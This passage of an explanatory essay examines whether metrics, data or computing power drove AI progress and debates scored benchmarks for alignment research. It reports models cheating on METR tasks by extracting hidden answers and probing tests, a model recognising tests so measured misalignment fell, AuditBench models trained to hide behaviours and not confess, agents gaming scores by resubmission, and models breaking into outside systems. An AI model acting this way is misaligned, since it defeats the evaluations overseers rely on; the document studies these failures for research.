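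This error rate is much higher than the 0.3% that checkers found among ImageNet's labels. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat, but checking an answer to a research-level problem may take as much skill as solving it. When a model's answer differs from the stored one, either could be wrong. Models that can solve the problems are therefore useful for finding mistakes in them, although Epoch AI still relied on people to confirm the errors.

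### Models that exploit their graders

The AI agents at OpenAI and Epoch AI were looking for faults to fix. A model under test or in training can benefit from a fault, as the CoastRunners boat did by circling in the lagoon. In coding tasks, a model may find a way to pass the tests without doing the work. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model must be capable enough to come across a flaw before exploiting it. A grader that was adequate for one generation of models may therefore fail with the next.

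METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main metric is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about two hours.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to discover what the hidden tests checked. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

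| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate Sol, which might have completed some of the tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success means including work that METR had expressly ruled out, and produces an estimate far beyond the range its tasks can measure.

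Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat. To judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, METR used other test results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

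## Metrics, data or computing power as the general explanation

All eight cases combined a metric, human data and a great deal of computing power, so writers can find examples to support any of the three. AlexNet won a contest after learning from a large labelled dataset on fast new chips. People looking for a general explanation have therefore turned to other evidence, such as the history of the whole field, trends across many systems and what companies spend.

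### Benchmarks and the narrowing of AI research

The most detailed argument for metrics is a sociological history. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers gave up the freedom to set their own goals.

Early researchers had plenty of freedom. The official who ran the US defence department's computing research from 1962 to 1964 believed in funding people rather than projects, and gave MIT $2.2 million in a single grant. By the 1980s, programme managers often couldn't judge the work they paid for, so they looked for nervousness in the people presenting it. Researchers demonstrated their theories on toy problems such as stacking virtual blocks, and had no agreed way to decide which theory was right.

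In 1987 DARPA held a contest between two speech recognition systems, one that followed rules written by people and one that used a statistical model trained on recordings. The statistical model won narrowly, then won decisively the next year against a larger field. Such models dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Two rounds of scoring settled a dispute that years of argument had not, which is good evidence that a metric can speed up a field. However, the statistical approach also needed computers and digital recordings that earlier researchers had lacked.

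Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives from the field's early decades. They also analysed about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 at 14 leading venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topics for keywords linked to five approaches, then estimated how quickly papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed significantly. For two decades, different approaches were popular at different times. In 2013, the year after AlexNet, the publication rate for deep learning rose sharply while the rates for the other approaches stayed flat. Because the total number of AI papers was growing rapidly, the other approaches' share of them shrank.

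They blame this narrowing partly on benchmarks. Once deep learning led the rankings, the safest way to get a publishable result was to make a small change to the leading network. Many older papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that needed little data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and the networks were so opaque that researchers had trouble judging them any other way.

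A few organisations also came to decide what the field measured. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch discusses a finding that datasets created by about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use.

The publication counts show what researchers worked on, but not how much their systems improved or why. Benchmarks had been spreading for 25 years while several approaches flourished, so benchmarks alone can't explain the change in 2013. Koch and Peterson don't claim otherwise, and write that deep learning took over because it gained more than its rivals from large datasets and faster chips. In their history, metrics mainly explain how quickly researchers recognised the winner and why so few kept exploring alternatives.

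A contest with a shared metric can also fail to produce much progress. In 2017 social scientists held a competition to predict how the lives of children in a long-running survey would turn out. Koch and Peterson report that the models of the time couldn't overcome the sparseness of the data. More data might have helped, or people's lives may be too unpredictable.

### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

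In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a bolder claim for metrics, proposing that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, whereas checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

In Wei's view a task is well suited to training if it meets five conditions:

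- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes only seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers from better to worse, as well as separating right from wrong.

One task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size without overlap. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate solutions and checks them, has worked on this problem. A program can measure any arrangement almost instantly, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer. Fitting a system too closely to one test was a worry with ImageNet, but it does no harm here because the only goal is to solve this one problem.

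Wei supports his law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark which fails any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, so it can't be used to show that AI learns those more slowly. Karpathy compares the two kinds of task, and sees rapid progress in mathematics and code, where a program can score each attempt, and slower progress in creative and strategic work. That seems right, though progress in creative work is also harder to measure, so some of the lag may not be real.

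A task can be easy to check but hard to learn. Suppose the task is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a particular 600-digit number. A computer can check an answer with one multiplication, but nobody knows a practical way to find the answer on an ordinary computer, and a near miss gives no useful hint. Wei limits his law to tasks that are possible to solve, but that limit doesn't separate the easy ones from the hard ones. Montezuma's Revenge had a clear score, but DQN made almost no progress on it.

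Under the law, metrics also get some of the credit for people's work. Wei notes that preparation can make a task much easier to check. In contest mathematics and programming, people often do this preparation by supplying correct answers and tests.

### New sources of data

Jack Morris argues almost the opposite in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He counts four breakthroughs and links each to a source of data that developers had not used on a large scale before:

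| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
| Transformers and language models | Text from the web |
| RLHF | People's judgements of what good text is |
| Reasoning models | Programs that check answers |

According to Morris, the ideas behind all four arguably date from the 1990s or earlier. Without AlexNet, researchers might have trained another design on ImageNet, and without Transformers, they might have trained LSTMs on web text. He mentions researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network in hundreds of ways, until it did about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that any model can learn only so much from a given dataset.

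James Betker reached a similar conclusion after training many image and text generators at OpenAI. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), he writes that nearly all sufficiently large models come to behave the same way if they train on the same dataset for long enough. Even image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. He concludes that a name such as "ChatGPT" really refers to a dataset.

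Betker published no measurements, but the scaling law for language models, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, helps interpret his observation. With unlimited parameters $N$ and unlimited text $D$, only $E$ remains, which depends on the kind of text, so the data would determine the result. Developers have limited budgets and never reach this limit, so it matters how quickly a design approaches it. If the Transformer saves as much computation as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a company restricted to LSTMs could not have afforded comparable models.

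The history doesn't fit Morris's list very well either. Teams had ImageNet's contest data in 2010 and 2011, but the big improvement came only when one of them tried a large neural network on GPUs. Koch and Peterson write that the other methods of the time couldn't exploit GPUs or large datasets to the same extent. Another neural network might have matched AlexNet, but the established methods probably couldn't have.

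The fourth row of the table uses "data" in an unusually broad sense. A program that checks answers contains no solutions for a model to learn from. The model writes the solutions itself, using a lot of computing power, and the program scores them. Morris counts reasoning models as a success for data, while under Wei's law they count as a success for metrics. Both descriptions fit, so reasoning models don't favour either explanation.

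Andrew Ng, a pioneer of large-scale deep learning, makes a more modest proposal that researchers can test. In *Data-Centric AI Development*, he describes an AI system as code plus data. In most benchmarks the data is fixed and researchers improve the code, so he suggests fixing the code and having them improve the data. They would need better tools, for example to find inconsistent labels and to decide which examples to add instead of collecting more of everything. DataComp-LM later ran a contest of this kind for language models and found large gains. Such contests allow a fair comparison of datasets, but they don't show that data matters more than methods in general.

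### How much data models need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes one of the strongest recent arguments for data as the main explanation. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. He thinks they have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and used computing power to produce it.

He compares models with people. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have taken in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much.

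Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope to close this gap with computing power alone. The scaling law suggests otherwise. For a fixed training budget, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large, so that the term with $N$ disappears. The term with $D$ can then grow by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$ without raising the total loss. The amount of text can therefore shrink from $D$ to $D'$, where

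$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the exponents that Hoffmann's team published, about 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, the result is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original text, a small reduction compared with a 50,000-fold gap. The calculation applies the formula to models far larger than those researchers fitted it to, but it is a good reason to doubt that model size can replace data.

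Patel also cites Epoch AI's finding that open models lag only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can train on a closed model's answers but can't copy its settings and training tricks that way, so catching up would take longer if those tricks were responsible for most of the progress.

This argument is weaker because a model's answers reflect everything that went into it, including the computing power and the tricks. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on 800,000 solutions and answers, most of which it found using reinforcement learning. A competitor who copied such solutions would benefit from that computation without paying for it. A short lag shows that competitors can copy results cheaply, but not how the leading company produced them. Methods also spread when laboratories publish them, as DeepSeek did.

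Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* defines software progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computing power and less data. By this definition, software progress doesn't depend on having ever more data. But the definition doesn't identify what caused past gains, some of which may have come from better training text.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), where he reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin.

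Sutton writes that most researchers work as if the available computing power were constant, in which case building in their own knowledge of chess or speech would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a fixed budget would buy 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A hand-written rule about chess openings might never help more than it did at first, while a method that can use the extra computation keeps improving. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

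AlexNet's history supports his view. Koch and Peterson call it nearly identical in design to LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Between the two, in 2007, Ng and his students showed that GPUs could greatly speed up neural network training. When Karpathy compared the old networks with modern practice in 2022, he found that, broadly, little had changed in 33 years apart from the size.

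"Nearly identical" overstates the similarity, because AlexNet overfitted badly without dropout, a technique LeNet lacked. LeNet also had no training dataset comparable to ImageNet. Still, metrics or data alone do not easily explain why a 23-year-old design beat its rivals only once fast enough chips were available.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to new AI agents, which they expect to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". In a talk that Physics World reported, Silver said that giving a system what people already know doesn't answer the deepest question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

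In their essay, though, Silver and Sutton credit recent advances in AI to training on massive amounts of human text and fine-tuning on experts' examples and preferences. They disagree with Patel more about what should come next than about how developers made today's language models.

### How human knowledge returns through the data

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that language models may contradict the bitter lesson, even though they seem to confirm it by using simple, general methods at enormous scale. Sutton warned researchers against building their own knowledge into a system, but his warning doesn't cover the knowledge that other people put into the training text.

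The post traces the confusion to the comparison with games. In chess or Go, a program can generate as much data as it needs, practise any position, and get equally reliable information from every game. With text, by contrast, people have to write it, developers have to use what exists, and the quality depends on why it was written. On this view, larger models have made AI more dependent on human knowledge and left researchers with less control over it. The post compares choosing training text to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

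Sutton himself isn't sure which side language models support. In remarks on Patel's podcast, quoted in the post, he called them a way of both using massive computation and putting in a lot of human knowledge. He wondered whether they would reach the limits of their data and lose out to systems that learn from experience.

The objection is convincing for much of what people ask chatbots. A model can't work out the customs of a small community, or last year's change in tax law, by practising alone. The post adds that a few common words and situations account for most language, and a huge number of rare ones make up the rest. Almost any large collection of text covers the common cases, but new cases keep appearing, so developers will always need fresh contributions.

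This argument is less convincing where a program can check the answers. The post rejects text written by language models as a way to avoid depending on human data, because those models learned from people. But if a model finds a correct solution that nobody had written down, and a program confirms it, training on that solution adds something that wasn't in the human text. The ICLR post partly allows for this by limiting its claim to subjects in which human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, as opposed to physics or abstract logic.

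### What human data costs

Some researchers have tried to compare data and computing power in dollars. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour. At those rates, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

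Kandpal and Raffel conclude that producing the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, and for DeepSeek-V3 they put the ratio as high as 6,000. Their assumed writing speed of 30 words a minute and wage of $3.85 an hour are both cautious, since someone writing a physics textbook would be slower and few experts would work for that wage. But nobody would pay to recreate every repetitive web page in a training set. Like the estimates for the Protein Data Bank, this is a replacement cost, and developers paid almost none of it. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that the people who produced the text deserve compensation.

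In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenue of companies that supply human data, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. They compared the total with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The human data cost about 3.1 times as much.

The ratio depends heavily on the decision to count only each model's final training run, which leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. If those experiments used three times as much computing power as the final runs, the total computing cost would quadruple and exceed the cost of human data. The data companies' revenue may also include work for other customers or for unreleased models.

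Zhu and Kang also report that spending on human data grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million. The whole market can't have grown that much, because Mercor added only $99 million, while Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

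They then examined two models whose developers had published more detail:

| Model | Training examples | Assumed cost of the data | Computing cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | About 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

Both data cost estimates assume a price of $100 per example. For MiniMax-M1, the data would cost more than the computation at any price above $3.57 per example, and for SkyRL-SQL at any price above 60 cents. The data would therefore still cost more if the assumed price were much too high, provided that people made the examples. But MiniMax didn't report labelling costs, and developers can often take problems from existing collections or have a language model write the answers. The figures also exclude the cost of training the models that both projects started from.

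The market for human data is growing. Bloomberg, which Zhu and Kang quote, reported that Scale AI expected its sales to more than double to $2 billion in 2025. Patel estimated that, by 2026, companies supplying expert data and training environments had revenue of billions of dollars a year. He writes that these companies have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He thinks each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, though this assumes developers will invest in data on a scale comparable to their spending on computing power.

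### Why spending doesn't measure contribution

These sums show that developers value human data, but they don't measure how much of a model's ability comes from it. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same 600 examples. One pays experts $60,000 to write them and the other finds them in a free public collection. The examples contribute equally to both models, yet they account for over 99% of the first company's training cost and none of the second's.

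An input can be essential even if developers pay little for it. Web text cost them very little compared with what it would cost to replace, and without it there would be no language models to improve. Low wages also distort comparisons of cost. Koch and Peterson note that Mechanical Turk let ImageNet's builders pay less than the minimum wage, which some researchers have since regretted. Hardt, who defends benchmarks as a driver of progress, accepts the criticism that large labelled datasets exploit marginalised workers who don't share in the profits. Paying ImageNet's workers more would have raised the dataset's cost without changing what AlexNet learned from it.

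A company's spending can be evidence of where the next improvement will come from. A company that can buy as much human data and computing power as it wants should shift money between them until an extra dollar brings the same gain from either. If companies are moving money towards expert data, they probably expect more from additional examples than they used to. But the shift is weak evidence of the value of the data they already have, and a company may also overpay because it fears falling behind.

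### Low prestige and secrecy

The published record may also understate the contribution of data work. In a contest with a fixed dataset, nobody can win by improving the data. Koch and Peterson write that leading benchmark results gradually became necessary for publication at the major machine learning conferences. Researchers therefore had good reason to spend their time on methods, and the literature contains far more experiments on methods than on data.

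Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees noticed growing respect for data work by 2023, but the ICLR post still calls on the field to start rewarding people who contribute high-quality knowledge, rather than only rewarding models. It compares the problem to peer review, which suffers because researchers advance their careers by writing papers and get little credit for careful reviewing.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet about data. A vice president at the speech technology company Nuance told Koch and Peterson that everyone used the same modelling technology and differed in their data and how they used it to train their models. For years companies published their network designs while keeping valuable datasets private. Kandpal and Raffel found that most language model developers disclose only the size of their training data.

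Secrecy can affect benchmarks as well. The ICLR post criticises OpenAI's exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, while it was reporting results on it, which the benchmark's creators hadn't disclosed. Even if OpenAI didn't train on the problems, a developer could use them to choose similar training data, and readers who didn't know about the access would probably have credited any resulting gain to a better model.

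Leading companies now hide many of their methods too. Koch and Peterson report that OpenAI stopped publishing full papers and code for its models after GPT-3. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the published record on the newest models understates the data work or the algorithms more.

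## What the history has been taken to show about alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developents intend, including in situations nobody has tested. It has no trusted score equivalent to the ImageNet error rate. If fields speed up once they have such a score, as speech recognition did in the 1980s, alignment researchers should probably build one. But OpenAI had no settled score for a good answer when it made ChatGPT, so the same history might suggest that alignment researchers can make progress without one.

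### The case for a score

In 2022, advocates of a pragmatic approach to AI safety argued that anyone starting on a new problem should first define a good metric. They based this on the computer scientist David McAllester's view that metrics fundamentally drive machine learning. A metric lets researchers compare very different methods and notice small gains that add up. The advocates cited computer vision as a cautionary example, where many able people spent years treating image recognition as applied mathematics and didn't solve it.

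They also pointed out that datasets stay useful longer than methods. Deep learning made most earlier techniques for vision and language obsolete, so a safety researcher in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that is still useful, but might have built a dataset that is.

The argument against metrics that depend heavily on human judgement, which was that people are slow, expensive and inconsistent, has held up less well. In the year it was made, InstructGPT's developers relied on human judgement to find improvements that public benchmarks missed.

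Sam Marks of Anthropic made a more specific proposal in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). Marks observes that researchers in other parts of machine learning can easily explain their jobs. Network designers try to lower perplexity, systems engineers try to raise throughput, and reinforcement learning researchers try to raise mean reward in standard environments. Alignment researchers have no similar measure to improve. Newcomers therefore don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and the field defers to a few senior people who disagree with one another.

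Marks accepts that these metrics are imperfect but says that, in practice, researchers rarely game perplexity. That is a fair point about comparing network designs on fixed text, but perplexity is a poor guide to choosing the text, so his example covers only part of how language models improved.

Marks's proposal concerns **alignment auditing**, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model. An AI agent then investigates the model many times, with and without a tool. If the agent finds the behaviour more often with the tool, the tool counts as progress. Marks suggests that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise this success rate on a standard set of test models.

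He adds that the metric wasn't ready, because there was only one good test model for open-ended audits. He also wants tests on faults that nobody planted, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

### Ngo's objection and Marks's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms, because great science produces new concepts, and often there is no number by which to compare them with the old ones. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. If physicists had settled on a number to improve after Galileo, Ngo argues, they would have missed most of what followed, because they had no idea which numbers mattered. He thinks alignment is a problem partly because machine learning researchers pursue scores and don't try to explain how their systems think.

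Ngo believes that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. He also considers some of the problems on Marks's list healthy. He thinks junior researchers should be unsure what to work on in a confusing field, and that the most important skill for them to learn is judging research for themselves. Ngo cites the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose iron rule Hardt adapted for machine learning, but draws nearly the opposite lesson to Hardt's. He argues that science works because researchers defer to what they observe, and that a metric backed by consensus makes them defer to their colleagues again.

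Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none. But he says he was proposing one specific metric, after long work on auditing, rather than recommending metrics in general, and that Ngo hadn't explained what was wrong with it. He also thinks Ngo's argument would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, even one without a metric. In his view, solving a problem that nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by detonating a bomb.

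ImageNet gives some support to both. Its scores convinced the sceptics without showing why neural networks worked. Vision researchers could make progress without that explanation because they could keep testing the networks on new pictures. Alignment researchers also want to predict what a system will do when it has more power or opportunity than in any test, and a score on existing tests is much weaker evidence about that.

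### Whether the test models are good enough

Two other researchers accepted more of the proposal but questioned the test models. Fabien Roger argued that building them is the hardest and most valuable part. He expects most tools to find a given hidden behaviour either nearly always or almost never, so raising the success rate from 50% to 60% matters much less than finding a tool that obviously works. Progress on language models, by contrast, often comes from combining many small gains.

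Marks agreed about the difficulty. He estimated that the first good test model took 8 to 12 person-months to build, though another might now take 1.5 to 3. But he defended the automated agents because they can repeat a test afresh, which a human auditor can't do after learning the answer. He also takes intermediate scores more seriously than Roger does.

Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that test models may not resemble the dangerous cases. Current models are bad at concealing information, so an auditor can often catch them just by talking to them. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems he worries about most. A tool that improves the score on these current models may be useless against a model that conceals its aims well. Marks confirmed that good test models had been very hard to make.

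### Proxy tasks in interpretability

A related dispute concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now prefers to choose a **proxy task**, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal, and use whatever method works best.

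The team's own experience shows how a metric can mislead. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Researchers scored them by how accurately a small number of parts could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more by testing whether classifiers built from these parts performed better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. This episode fits Ngo's warning about bad metrics, although the team's solution was a better metric.

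The team also described a failure in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition inside the network, the rate rose to about 8%.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also worked on the reward model experiments, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future systems if people understand why it works. He also thinks the ambitious approach already has good metrics. For instance, researchers can test whether a small circuit produces some behaviour by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains.

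According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest such metrics, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move to stronger ones over time. An explanation of one simple behaviour published in 2022 involved over two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't direct, because the group trained new networks to be easy to interpret.

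One commenter objected that fully understanding networks is probably impossible because they absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Gao and the DeepMind team both want measurable feedback and disagree mainly about what to measure. But if every method scores zero on a metric, researchers learn as little from it as DQN did from Montezuma's Revenge.

### AuditBench

Marks and his colleagues put his proposal into practice in March 2026 with *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

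Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Before this step, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of test conversations and those trained on demonstrations in about 9%. They reported that the stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

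An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting, run by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
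| The same three, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tool that probes models in conversation | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

One of the successful tools had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. It worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, and this clue led the agent to the behaviour. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model, but it rarely did so through conversation alone.

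That result fits Roger's expectation that a tool will either obviously help or not. Results for a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation were more mixed. The agent found the bias once in 16 attempts without extra tools, 8 times with sparse autoencoders and 15 times with the best prompting tools.

Some tools produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone but didn't help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, the agent never used it. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A simpler metric that scored each tool's output would have missed these problems. But the agent's success rate partly measures how well Haiku 4.5 uses tools, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

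A more serious weakness is that the results depend on how the test models were made. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, trained on documents and with the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2% for the hardest, trained on demonstrations and with the stronger secrecy training. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools made the agent less successful, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. ImageNet was useful largely because its rankings of models held up on new pictures, whereas AuditBench's rankings of tools hold up much less well across its own test models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of these models best resemble future systems.

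This supports Greenblatt's concern, though it also shows that a benchmark's designers can discover its limits by varying the test models. All the main results come from one base model with implanted behaviours, which may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

### Automated researchers with scores to improve

Once an alignment problem has a score, an AI agent can try to improve that score, much as Karpathy's agent lowered a language model's loss. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training).

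For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could see one another's results. On each of three to five benchmarks, their score was the share of the possible improvement they had achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

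A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops more than the ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

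The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. For each problem, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over, which is useful evidence for building several different tests of the same problem.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours on an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

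Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for six human researchers. The conditions of the comparison strongly favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. An agent's best score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The 20% is an average over the researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best proposal. Chen and colleagues read the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

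In another test, an agent based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was trying to raise its score on that audit, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full training.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Companies that privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena can similarly benefit from noise.

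The study covers only problems that already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no metric to improve when a failure is new or too rare to measure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work within alignment research by how easy they are to evaluate. He considers tasks with a numerical score to raise the easiest, followed by ordinary experimental science. He expects the most trouble with conceptual research, which people evaluate largely by thinking about the arguments.

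### Chat assistants as a precedent

The development of chat assistants is a precedent for progress without a settled metric. OpenAI's researchers improved the assistants by inspecting their answers and revising the instructions given to labellers. Waiting for a better automatic score than ROUGE would have delayed this work.

The precedent applies best to faults that people can recognise, such as a summary that copies its source or an answer that ignores the question. A hidden loyalty may not show in any answer the reader sees, and a model that detects tests may behave well whenever someone is checking. In these cases human inspection has the same limit as an automatic score, because both depend on the behaviour they observe.

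Developers of chat assistants could also learn from faults after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Anthropic did much the same in 2026, after its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. It admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, and has since added tests for the behaviour. Anthropic still calls it an open research problem to build alignment tests that represent how a model will behave in use.
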